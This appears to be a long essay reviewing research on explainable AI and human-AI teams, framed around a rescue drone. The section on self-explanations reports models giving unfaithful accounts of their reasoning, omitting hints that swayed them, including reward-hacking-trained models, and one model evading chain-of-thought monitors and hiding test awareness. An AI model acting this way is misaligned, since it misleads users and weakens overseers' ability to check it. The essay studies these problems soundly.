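It is hard to infer understanding from joint results, as an experiment in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* shows. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people decide whether each proposed landing of a space probe on Mars should go ahead, with advice from a simulated AI. Only some of them saw information about dust storms, satellites and the angle of entry. Before seeing the AI's advice, people with this information typically made the same decision as the AI 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 percent for the others.

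Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the information improved people's understanding of the AI without explaining its internal workings. That may be so, but the simulated AI was always right, as they acknowledge. People who had learned to judge landings would therefore agree with it even if they knew nothing about it. Testing people with an AI that sometimes made mistakes could show whether they also knew when to disagree.

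### A standard for team partners

A combination of three criteria is defensible for a search team, where no single criterion is enough. Ines understands the drone well enough for a task if she can predict the behavior her work depends on, recognize when her predictions or the drone's judgments are likely to be wrong, and stop, redirect or work around the drone in time.

How accurate she needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the drone is right, G the gain from relying on it when it is right and L the loss when it is wrong. If doing without the drone neither gains nor loses anything, she should rely on it when

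p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

With Marvin's payoffs, the threshold is 16 / (4 + 16), or 80 percent. Workers only needed to know that Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time on a kind of object, not whether the figure was 90 or 95. If the drone suggests a corridor that may save Ines two minutes or delay her by two minutes, the threshold is 50 percent. If it reports that a room is empty and a mistake would leave someone to die, the threshold is close to 100 percent, and she needs to know the drone's weaknesses in much more detail.

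The most serious objection to this standard is that someone can meet it without knowing why the system behaves as it does. Blaha and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Hannon, who holds that understanding involves grasping connections, not just receiving information. Ines could meet the standard by memorizing a long list of what the drone does in each situation and where it fails, just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing that the moon causes tides. But she couldn't tell a family why the drone had skipped their apartment.

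A memorized list works only for the situations on it. A collapsed building keeps producing new ones, so Ines will often need to know the reasons for the drone's behavior to recognize when her predictions are likely to fail. If she knows that the drone leaves because its battery is low, not because twenty minutes have passed, she can expect trouble on her first cold morning with it. The more varied the work, the more reasons the standard requires her to know. A forklift driver who shares a fixed route with a warehouse robot may need almost none to understand the robot well enough to work beside it.

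Ines may need to know more to explain a decision to a family than she needed during the search. The standard therefore covers what a partner needs to understand for a particular job, not what understanding is in general. Tests can't fully establish that a partner meets this standard, because someone who passes them may still be relying on a habit that fails in conditions nobody thought to test.

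## Whether a system's account of itself is true

Ines will often have to learn the drone's reasons from the drone itself. Suppose it skips apartment 3C and she asks why. It replies, "The floor is sagging." She asks whether it would have gone in if the floor had been flat, and it says yes. Paul hears all this on the radio. Grounding has gone well in this conversation, because everyone understood what everyone else meant.

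But suppose the drone actually skipped 3C because its radio signal was weak there. The signal is just as weak on the fourth floor, so the drone skips two more apartments, even though their floors are flat. Ines sees from the corridor that the floors are flat. Because she and Paul share a false belief about how the drone chooses rooms, she assumes it has searched both apartments and marks them as cleared.

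Grounding establishes what a speaker meant, but not whether it is true. Ines's follow-up question didn't help because the same software answered it, and it would probably have answered yes whether or not the explanation was true. Clear communication made things worse, since a garbled answer would have left her unsure. The drone's language software may also store the explanation and repeat it consistently for weeks, while its flight software keeps responding to the radio signal.

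### Plausible, faithful and accurate

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the listener. It is faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the output. Neither makes it an accurate statement about the task, which in this case means about the building. "The floor is sagging" sounds the same to Ines in four different situations:

| Is the floor sagging? | Why the drone skipped the room | Faithful? | Accurate about the floor? |
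| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | It detected the sag | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The radio signal was weak | No | Yes |
| No | Dust made its software register a sag | Yes | No |
| No | The radio signal was weak | No | No |

If the explanation is unfaithful, Ines will mispredict what the drone will do. If it is inaccurate about the floor, she may avoid a room she could have searched safely. Paul can check the floor by looking at the ceiling of the apartment below, but he can't check the drone's reasons that way.

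### How a language model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares a language model's account of its work with what happened inside it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

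Their tracing showed a different method, with two calculations running side by side:

- A rough calculation added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a sum near 92.
- A precise calculation used only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so this method never carries a 1.

A single unit in a language model is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so to find this, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features correspond to something a person can name. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature, for example, was active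 when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced the answer "95".

Such a trace is only a hypothesis, because the substitute is imperfect. The researchers tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model and observing what it did. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in journal citations, where the model was predicting a year of publication. In one citation, the model predicted 1995, the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's founding, 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

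The model's explanation that it carried the 1 correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe the computation found in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, through adjustments that made its answers more accurate, without anyone specifying a method.

An unfaithful account of a sum does little harm when the sum is right, but in another case the written steps hid a real problem. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote that down as the cosine. Anthropic, introducing this research, asks whether a model's steps are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion", and in this case they were. When the researchers changed the user's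 answer, the written steps led to the new one. With an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

This kind of tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method doesn't explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, so it couldn't show why Claude used the user's answer. There is therefore good evidence that Claude combined an estimate with a last digit, but weaker evidence that it did nothing else.

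### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their design and repeats it with other models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, this time with a hint that points to one of the options.
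3. If it switches to that option, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all influenced answers.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints in their reasoning at rates as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate greater honesty. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

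Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned them in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7 to 89.9 percent between models, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claims | Reasoning mentions it |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
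| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag labels this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39 percent in the first experiment and 74.8 percent in the second, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. The rate also depends on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same answers in three ways and got overall rates from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, while a stricter judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the hints and the scoring method.

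A model's explanation can omit helpful hints as well as misleading ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. A teammate could thus get a correct answer from the model without learning what the answer depended on.

Partners usually see a system's answer but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 11.8 percent, they appeared in neither. This is a crude measure, since words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. The prompt also told the model to select one option, so it had little reason to discuss what influenced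 it. Still, a user who read only the answers would have missed most of the information about what shaped them.

Models that write out their reasoning seem to explain themselves more faithfully than those that don't. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted hints significantly more often. But hint experiments work only on models that follow the hints, which newer models do less often. If a model ignores every hint, researchers can't test whether it admits to using them, and its explanations of ordinary decisions may be no more faithful than those of older models.

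### Written reasoning in late 2026

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't fully faithful. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing. The reasoning could leave out most of the model's computation and still reveal that the model is about to delete the wrong files.

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could sometimes avoid detection, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI also reports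 that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

These tests measure whether a monitor can catch misconduct, so they don't show that Astra explains ordinary decisions to users less faithfully. But they do weaken the case for relying on a model's reasoning to check its account of itself, which had been the easiest method. OpenAI concludes that it also needs other ways to audit models.

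The trend may continue. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### What a model is able to report

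Whether a model can give a true account of itself depends on what information about itself it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that it can put into words.

Let h be the model's internal state at some layer and h_final its state at the last layer, from which it picks its next word. The researchers measured how a small change in h shifts h_final, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

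J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Applying J to a state and scoring the result against the model's vocabulary gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out connections that exist in only one of them. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

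The model used these reportable representations in its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, it could still write fluently but struggled with more complex problems. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, these representations are not involved in most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

This suggests that a model can accurately report some of its own processing but not most of it. The shortcut for last digits may well belong to the part it can't report, though the opening experiments don't test this. A model also may not report what it can. The researchers sometimes found signs that a model had recognized a situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. Their method is also approximate. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results for the first third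 of the layers are mostly noise.

### Accounts that help someone predict

Another way to judge a self-explanation is to ask whether it helps a partner predict the system, which makes it a matter of simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of avoidable mistakes that the explanations removed:

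(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, the score is 0.08 / 0.30, or 27 percent of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so every model's explanations helped on average. Scores varied by subject, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes.

Mayne and colleagues tested the models for self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so a capable model that could only infer another model's reasons still provided most of what made the explanations useful.

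Some explanations did harm. For most of the larger models, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation in between 6 and 9 percent of cases, which the researchers call highly misleading. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The victims' sex had evidently affected its choice, but the explanation gave no sign of this.

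The predictors were also language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 700 questions. One volunteer gave up a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is worrying for a team. Ines would be safer with an explanation that didn't make her overestimate how well she could predict the system.

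### When nobody can look inside

These findings support two views of how a partner should treat a system's account of itself. One is that such accounts are too unreliable to base shared knowledge on until someone has checked them against the system's internals or behavior. Lindsey and colleagues lean toward this view for medicine, where they think relying on a model's written reasoning may not be acceptable. The other view, which Mayne and colleagues defend, is that imperfect accounts are worth having if they improve predictions.

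People's accounts of themselves are imperfect too. If Paul says he stopped the winch because the cable looked frayed, the real reason may be that he was tired. Ines can still reasonably expect him to stop when he next sees a frayed cable. The comparison is fair, but Ines is better able to judge Paul's account than the drone's. She has a lifetime of practice in noticing when people's reasons don't add up, and she can see that Paul is exhausted. She has no such experience with the drone, whose errors may follow patterns that no person's would.

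How much an account must improve predictions depends on the decision. Suppose the drone's explanations raise the accuracy of Ines's predictions from 70 to 78 percent. When she guesses which corridor it will take, a wrong prediction might do three times as much harm as a right one does good. The rule for reliance in the previous section then sets the threshold at 75 percent, and the explanations make the drone worth relying on. When she decides whether an apartment is empty, a wrong prediction might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold is then 90 percent, so she shouldn't rely on her prediction even with the explanations.

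If Marta takes the stricter view, someone has to check the drone's account at another time, since she can't do it on the stairs. Before the search, she can fly the drone past a sagging floor where the signal is strong and a flat floor where the signal is weak, and see which room it skips. That test would have exposed the false account of 3C in a few minutes, without tracing millions of features. If the drone's navigation uses explicit rules, she can also have it transmit the rule it applied instead of generating a reason.

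Marta can't test every explanation in advance, and if the drone keeps learning, the ones she has tested may no longer be accurate. The stricter view is right for decisions that could lead to a death, and an unchecked explanation should count only as a guess about how the drone works. During the search, Ines can often do without an explanation. Before she marks the two fourth-floor apartments as cleared, she can ask the drone which rooms it has entered, and it can report them from its flight log.

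## What explanations do to team performance: the experiments

Even if Marta has run her tests and the drone now gives true reasons, the search team may do no better than before. Ines might miss an explanation because she is climbing, or hear it and still accept a mistaken report about the next room. She might also judge every report correctly but take so long that the team searches fewer rooms.

DARPA's assumed path from explanation to performance therefore depends on three steps. The explanation has to improve a person's understanding of the system. That understanding has to improve her decisions about when to rely on it. Those decisions have to improve the joint result enough to outweigh the time and attention the explanation takes. Hase and Bansal's prediction tests examined the first step and found mostly small or uncertain gains, but even a clear gain there would not show that the other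 two steps hold.

The goal at the second link is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The most demanding goal at the third link is complementary performance, in which the team does better than either the person or the AI would do alone:

team > max(person alone, AI alone).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy and distinguishes it from human augmentation, in which the team only has to beat the person alone. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law or ethics requires a person to decide. But if the AI alone would have scored higher than the team, adding the person made the result worse.

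### Accepting more advice without judging it better

Suppose the drone reports 100 rooms as empty. Of these, 80 are empty and 20 have someone inside. Ines can accept each report, or reject it and search the room.

| | Right reports accepted (of 80) | Wrong reports accepted (of 20) | Rooms judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines judges without the drone | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| She sees its reports | 56 | 10 | 66 |
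| She also sees explanations | 68 | 13 | 75 |
| The team accepts every report | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Explanations help her tell right reports from wrong ones | 72 | 6 | 86 |

In the first row, "accepted" means that she reached the same conclusion as the drone by herself.

The explanations in the third row raise her acceptance of right reports from 70 to 85 percent and of wrong reports from 50 to 65 percent. Both rise by 15 points, so she is no better at telling them apart. Her accuracy still improves by nine points because most of the reports are right. If p is the share of right reports and acceptance of both kinds rises by d, accuracy changes by

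d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1).

This is positive whenever the drone is right more than half the time. The team would have scored 80 by accepting everything, but an experimenter who compared only 66 with 75 might conclude that explanations had taught Ines when to trust the drone. Only the last row shows complementary performance.

The count also gives every mistake the same weight. If leaving someone behind does nine times as much harm as searching an empty room, the total harm without explanations is 24 + 9 × 10 = 114. With them it rises to 12 + 9 × 13 = 129, so the explanations make the search worse even though they raise accuracy.

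### Explanations against a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier evidence for explanations came from studies where the AI did better alone than with a person. They list eight such results. In one study they cite, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone reached 87 percent.

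They therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would not be enough. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions right. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent on the reviews, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

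One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of these explanations:

- the evidence for the recommended answer
- the evidence for the recommended answer and for its closest rival
- an adaptive version, which added the rival's evidence only when the AI was less confident than usual

For reviews, the evidence was highlighted words. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book because they found no program that could generate reasonable ones.

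On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI alone scored 84 percent. People scored 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88 percent with highlights for the recommended answer as well. The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but no explanation was significantly better than the confidence score alone.

Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. If an AI is right 84 percent of the time, these effects cancel out only when acceptance of wrong advice rises about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. This is possible because people already accept most of the right advice, so that acceptance has less room to rise.

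On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on it less.

The adaptive version was an attempt to make people doubt the AI when it was more likely to be wrong. For both kinds of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 cases with lower confidence. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was still right about 18 of the 25, so someone who reversed every answer in those cases would have lost 18 correct answers to gain seven. To benefit from doubting the AI, people also had to work out which answers to reject.

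This is good evidence against using highlights to catch mistakes, but not against communication in general. The confidence score is also a form of communication, and it was fairly informative here because the researchers had adjusted it to match the AI's actual accuracy on reviews. The hedges in the puzzle studies were much less informative. The experiment also did not compare speed, and some participants said they used the highlights to read faster.

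### Making people think before they see the advice

People may not examine individual explanations at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that an explanation often just makes a system seem competent. To counter this, they borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

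In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for three of the 12 scored meals in each version. In the ordinary versions, the advice and its explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a confidence score. In the forcing versions, people had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

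| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the advice about a meal was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people subjected to forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no advice. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference.

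When the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. That loss of about five points nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain from forcing on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. On these figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. This is a rough calculation, and the five-point loss could be chance, but it suggests that forcing suits unreliable systems better than very reliable ones.

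The people who gained most from forcing may have been those who enjoy mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people with high scores. The change among people with low scores, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the difference depends on the measure. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong.

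Every version with advice included an explanation. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting explained advice and can't show whether the explanations themselves helped.

### Explanations while the person is working

Participants in these two experiments only judged advice. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations from a partner working alongside the participant. As with Gu's later review tool, the task was to build a house in Minecraft with an agent that couldn't place blocks itself.

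In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase about the agent's current decision, and the agent's decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers gave them a version of Endsley's test of situation awareness.

Both explanations improved people's comprehension, and the tree also improved their predictions of what the agent would do. Neither improved their perception of the current state, probably because they could already see the agent's screen.

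In the second experiment, 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built a house alone and then built one with the agent under each condition. The researchers measured how long they took and used their solo times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices.

Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The tree was no better for them than no explanation, although it had improved understanding the most in the first experiment. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing as well as its plan.

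Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already anticipate the agent well enough, so reading about it hurt them more than it helped. This fits the earlier rule for when a message is worth sending, since the agent was unlikely to surprise the experts. Yet the participants as a whole rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to what helped them work.

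The difference between experts and novices needs to be replicated, because both groups were small and the researchers chose the cutoff between them after looking at the solo times. They had also adjusted the agent in a pilot study to be highly cooperative. Even experts might have found the tree worth reading if the agent had been less predictable.

### Pooling the experiments, before and after generative AI

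A meta-analysis can show whether such findings are typical. The one by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences by Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation.

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Their system uses AI agents to find and read papers and extract the results, and it keeps updating itself. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set.

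| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both, teams beat people working alone but did worse on average than the better of the two partners. The problem persists with newer AI. Similarly, Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a healthcare review in which AI often improved clinicians' performance, but combinations of clinicians and AI seldom showed strong complementarity.

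The 2024 analysis had given some reason to expect a better result. Teams did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27), but did better on creation tasks, such as writing (g = 0.19). That gain was not clearly above zero, since it came from only 34 results, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks. The authors recommended more work on creation tasks with generative AI. The 2026 average is still negative, though it mixes the two kinds of task.

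Explanations made little difference in the 2024 data. Teams scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them when compared with the better partner, and 0.62 with and 0.65 without when compared with the person alone. Neither difference was significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give explanations less attention. This goes a bit far, because they counted all explanations as the same treatment, so the effects of helpful and harmful kinds could cancel out.

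In 2026, they found that AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This partly reverses the earlier result, but it does not show that people relied on AI more appropriately. As the example of the empty rooms shows, a person who accepts more advice from a good system will also beat her solo score. They report no such association for gains over the better partner, which would be a more informative comparison.

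There are other reasons for caution. The experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They treat these findings as ideas for future experiments. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Because they accept only peer-reviewed papers, many of the AI models covered are probably well behind today's.

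Two of the 2026 experiments described earlier add evidence on language models. Hong and Roth's volunteers became more confident in their predictions of GPT-4 after reading its explanations but hardly more accurate, which agrees with the older results. Poelitz and colleagues' judges, however, accepted fewer wrong moves, but no fewer right ones, after reading a precise description of the chosen piece. The description made their reliance more appropriate, which the highlights in the review experiments didn't do.

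### Why the results conflict

The judges in the puzzle experiment could check the description in a few seconds, because they could see the target pattern and notice that a described piece didn't belong in it. A person checking whether the highlighted words in a beer review are misleading has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Only about 5 percent of the people who saw explanations in that study said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and this was even rarer for the LSAT, where checking an argument is hard work.

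Suppose the drone reports that a bathroom is empty because its heat camera found nobody through the wall. Ines knows that the wall is concrete and that the camera doesn't work through concrete, so she can reject the report at once. If the drone's only explanation is that the bathroom resembles other empty rooms, she has to search the bathroom to check the report. The first explanation saves her work because it lets her find the mistake quickly.

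She can use it because she knows something that the drone's software doesn't take into account. The judges in the puzzle experiment had a similar advantage, since the model couldn't see the target. In the review experiments, the person and the AI read the same text, so the person could add only a different reading of it. But having extra information isn't enough. The simulated AI in the food experiment had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates, which people could see in the photograph. Nearly half found it without advice, but only 8 percent did when wrong advice appeared immediately, apparently because people stopped looking.

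A person's skill compared with the AI's also matters. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams outperformed both partners when the person alone was better than the AI alone (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better on that task by accepting all the AI's answers. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing bad advice about it.

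This seems to contradict the Minecraft result, in which explanations slowed experts down. But those experts were trying to finish a house, not find mistakes in the agent's advice, and they already knew roughly what the agent would do. Expertise makes an explanation easier to use but also less likely to be needed, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

Workload determines how much an explanation disrupts a task. Someone sorting reviews can read a few highlighted words with little disruption because she is already looking at the review, whereas someone laying blocks has to look away from them to read an explanation. The Minecraft players had no fire or falling masonry to worry about, so an explanation could be considerably more disruptive for Ines on a staircase. None of the three experiments varied time pressure while keeping the explanations and task the same, which would be a useful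 next step.

### From one adviser to a team

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which one person judges an AI system's advice. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A search team spends much of its time on other kinds of work. When the drone turns around, Ines has to decide where to go without a recommendation to accept or reject, and her decision changes what the drone should do next.

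Some of the findings probably carry over. Ines will sometimes receive reports that she can accept or reject, and she may well find an explained report more convincing whether or not it is true. But the experiments may make reliance look too easy, because the people who sorted reviews learned after each answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to discover the AI's error boundary. Ines may not learn for days that a room she marked as empty was occupied.

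The experiments are less informative about benefits that take time to appear. The review sessions lasted 13 minutes on average. An explanation that takes up ten seconds of Ines's time today might save her a minute on every later search, but an experiment that short would mainly record the lost seconds. She might also read explanations carefully on the first day and ignore them by the tenth. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time in their actual working conditions.

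The Minecraft experiment is the closest of the three to teamwork, because both partners acted and needed each other's work. But the person could not send messages to the agent, so the experiment tested communication only from the agent to the person.

Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than the person and passed the rest to the person. Together they reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for the person alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In another, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists told an AI system which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the system then made the assessment. Together they were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone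 and 87 percent for the AI alone. In the third, on summarizing posts, people who edited the AI's drafts produced slightly worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better team results relative to both the person alone and the better partner. This is again only an association, but it suggests that a team may gain more from deciding who does what than from explaining each decision to a person who has to approve it. In the therapists' case, the useful message also went from the person to the machine.

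### Would a conversation work better?

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that these experiments tested a poor substitute for explanation. A highlighted word or a decision tree is the same for everyone and can't answer questions, unlike the kind of conversation Tim Miller describes. Bansal and colleagues themselves suggest that an AI could argue against its own answer, or summarize the evidence for several answers and let the person ask for more about the ones she doubts.

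The reply is reasonable and fits the finding that checking is what matters. A person who can ask questions may reach the checkable part of an explanation sooner. The therapists' experiment offers some indirect support, since their feedback led to better assessments. However, they gave feedback on set features rather than having an open conversation, and the system was not justifying a recommendation.

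Other evidence suggests that conversation can have the same weakness as a fixed explanation. In Zheng and colleagues' study, clarifying questions made people accept more of the assistant's answers, both correct and flawed. Two-way communication lowered performance in the fast-paced experiment on mutual theory of mind. The AI systems in the 2026 meta-analysis were all generative, and many such systems can hold a conversation, but the average team still did worse than the better partner alone.

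None of these results is a direct test. Zheng's assistant did not answer questions about its reasons, and the meta-analysis doesn't separate conversations from single answers. In a direct test, researchers would give people the same right and wrong advice with either a confidence score, a fixed explanation or the chance to ask questions. They would record how often people accepted each kind of advice and how long they took, over several sessions.

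The result might depend on what people ask. If Ines asks the drone, "Are you sure the bathroom is empty?", it can repeat its mistake more confidently. If she asks, "Did you go in, or did you use the heat camera from the corridor?", she can compare its answer with what she knows about concrete walls.
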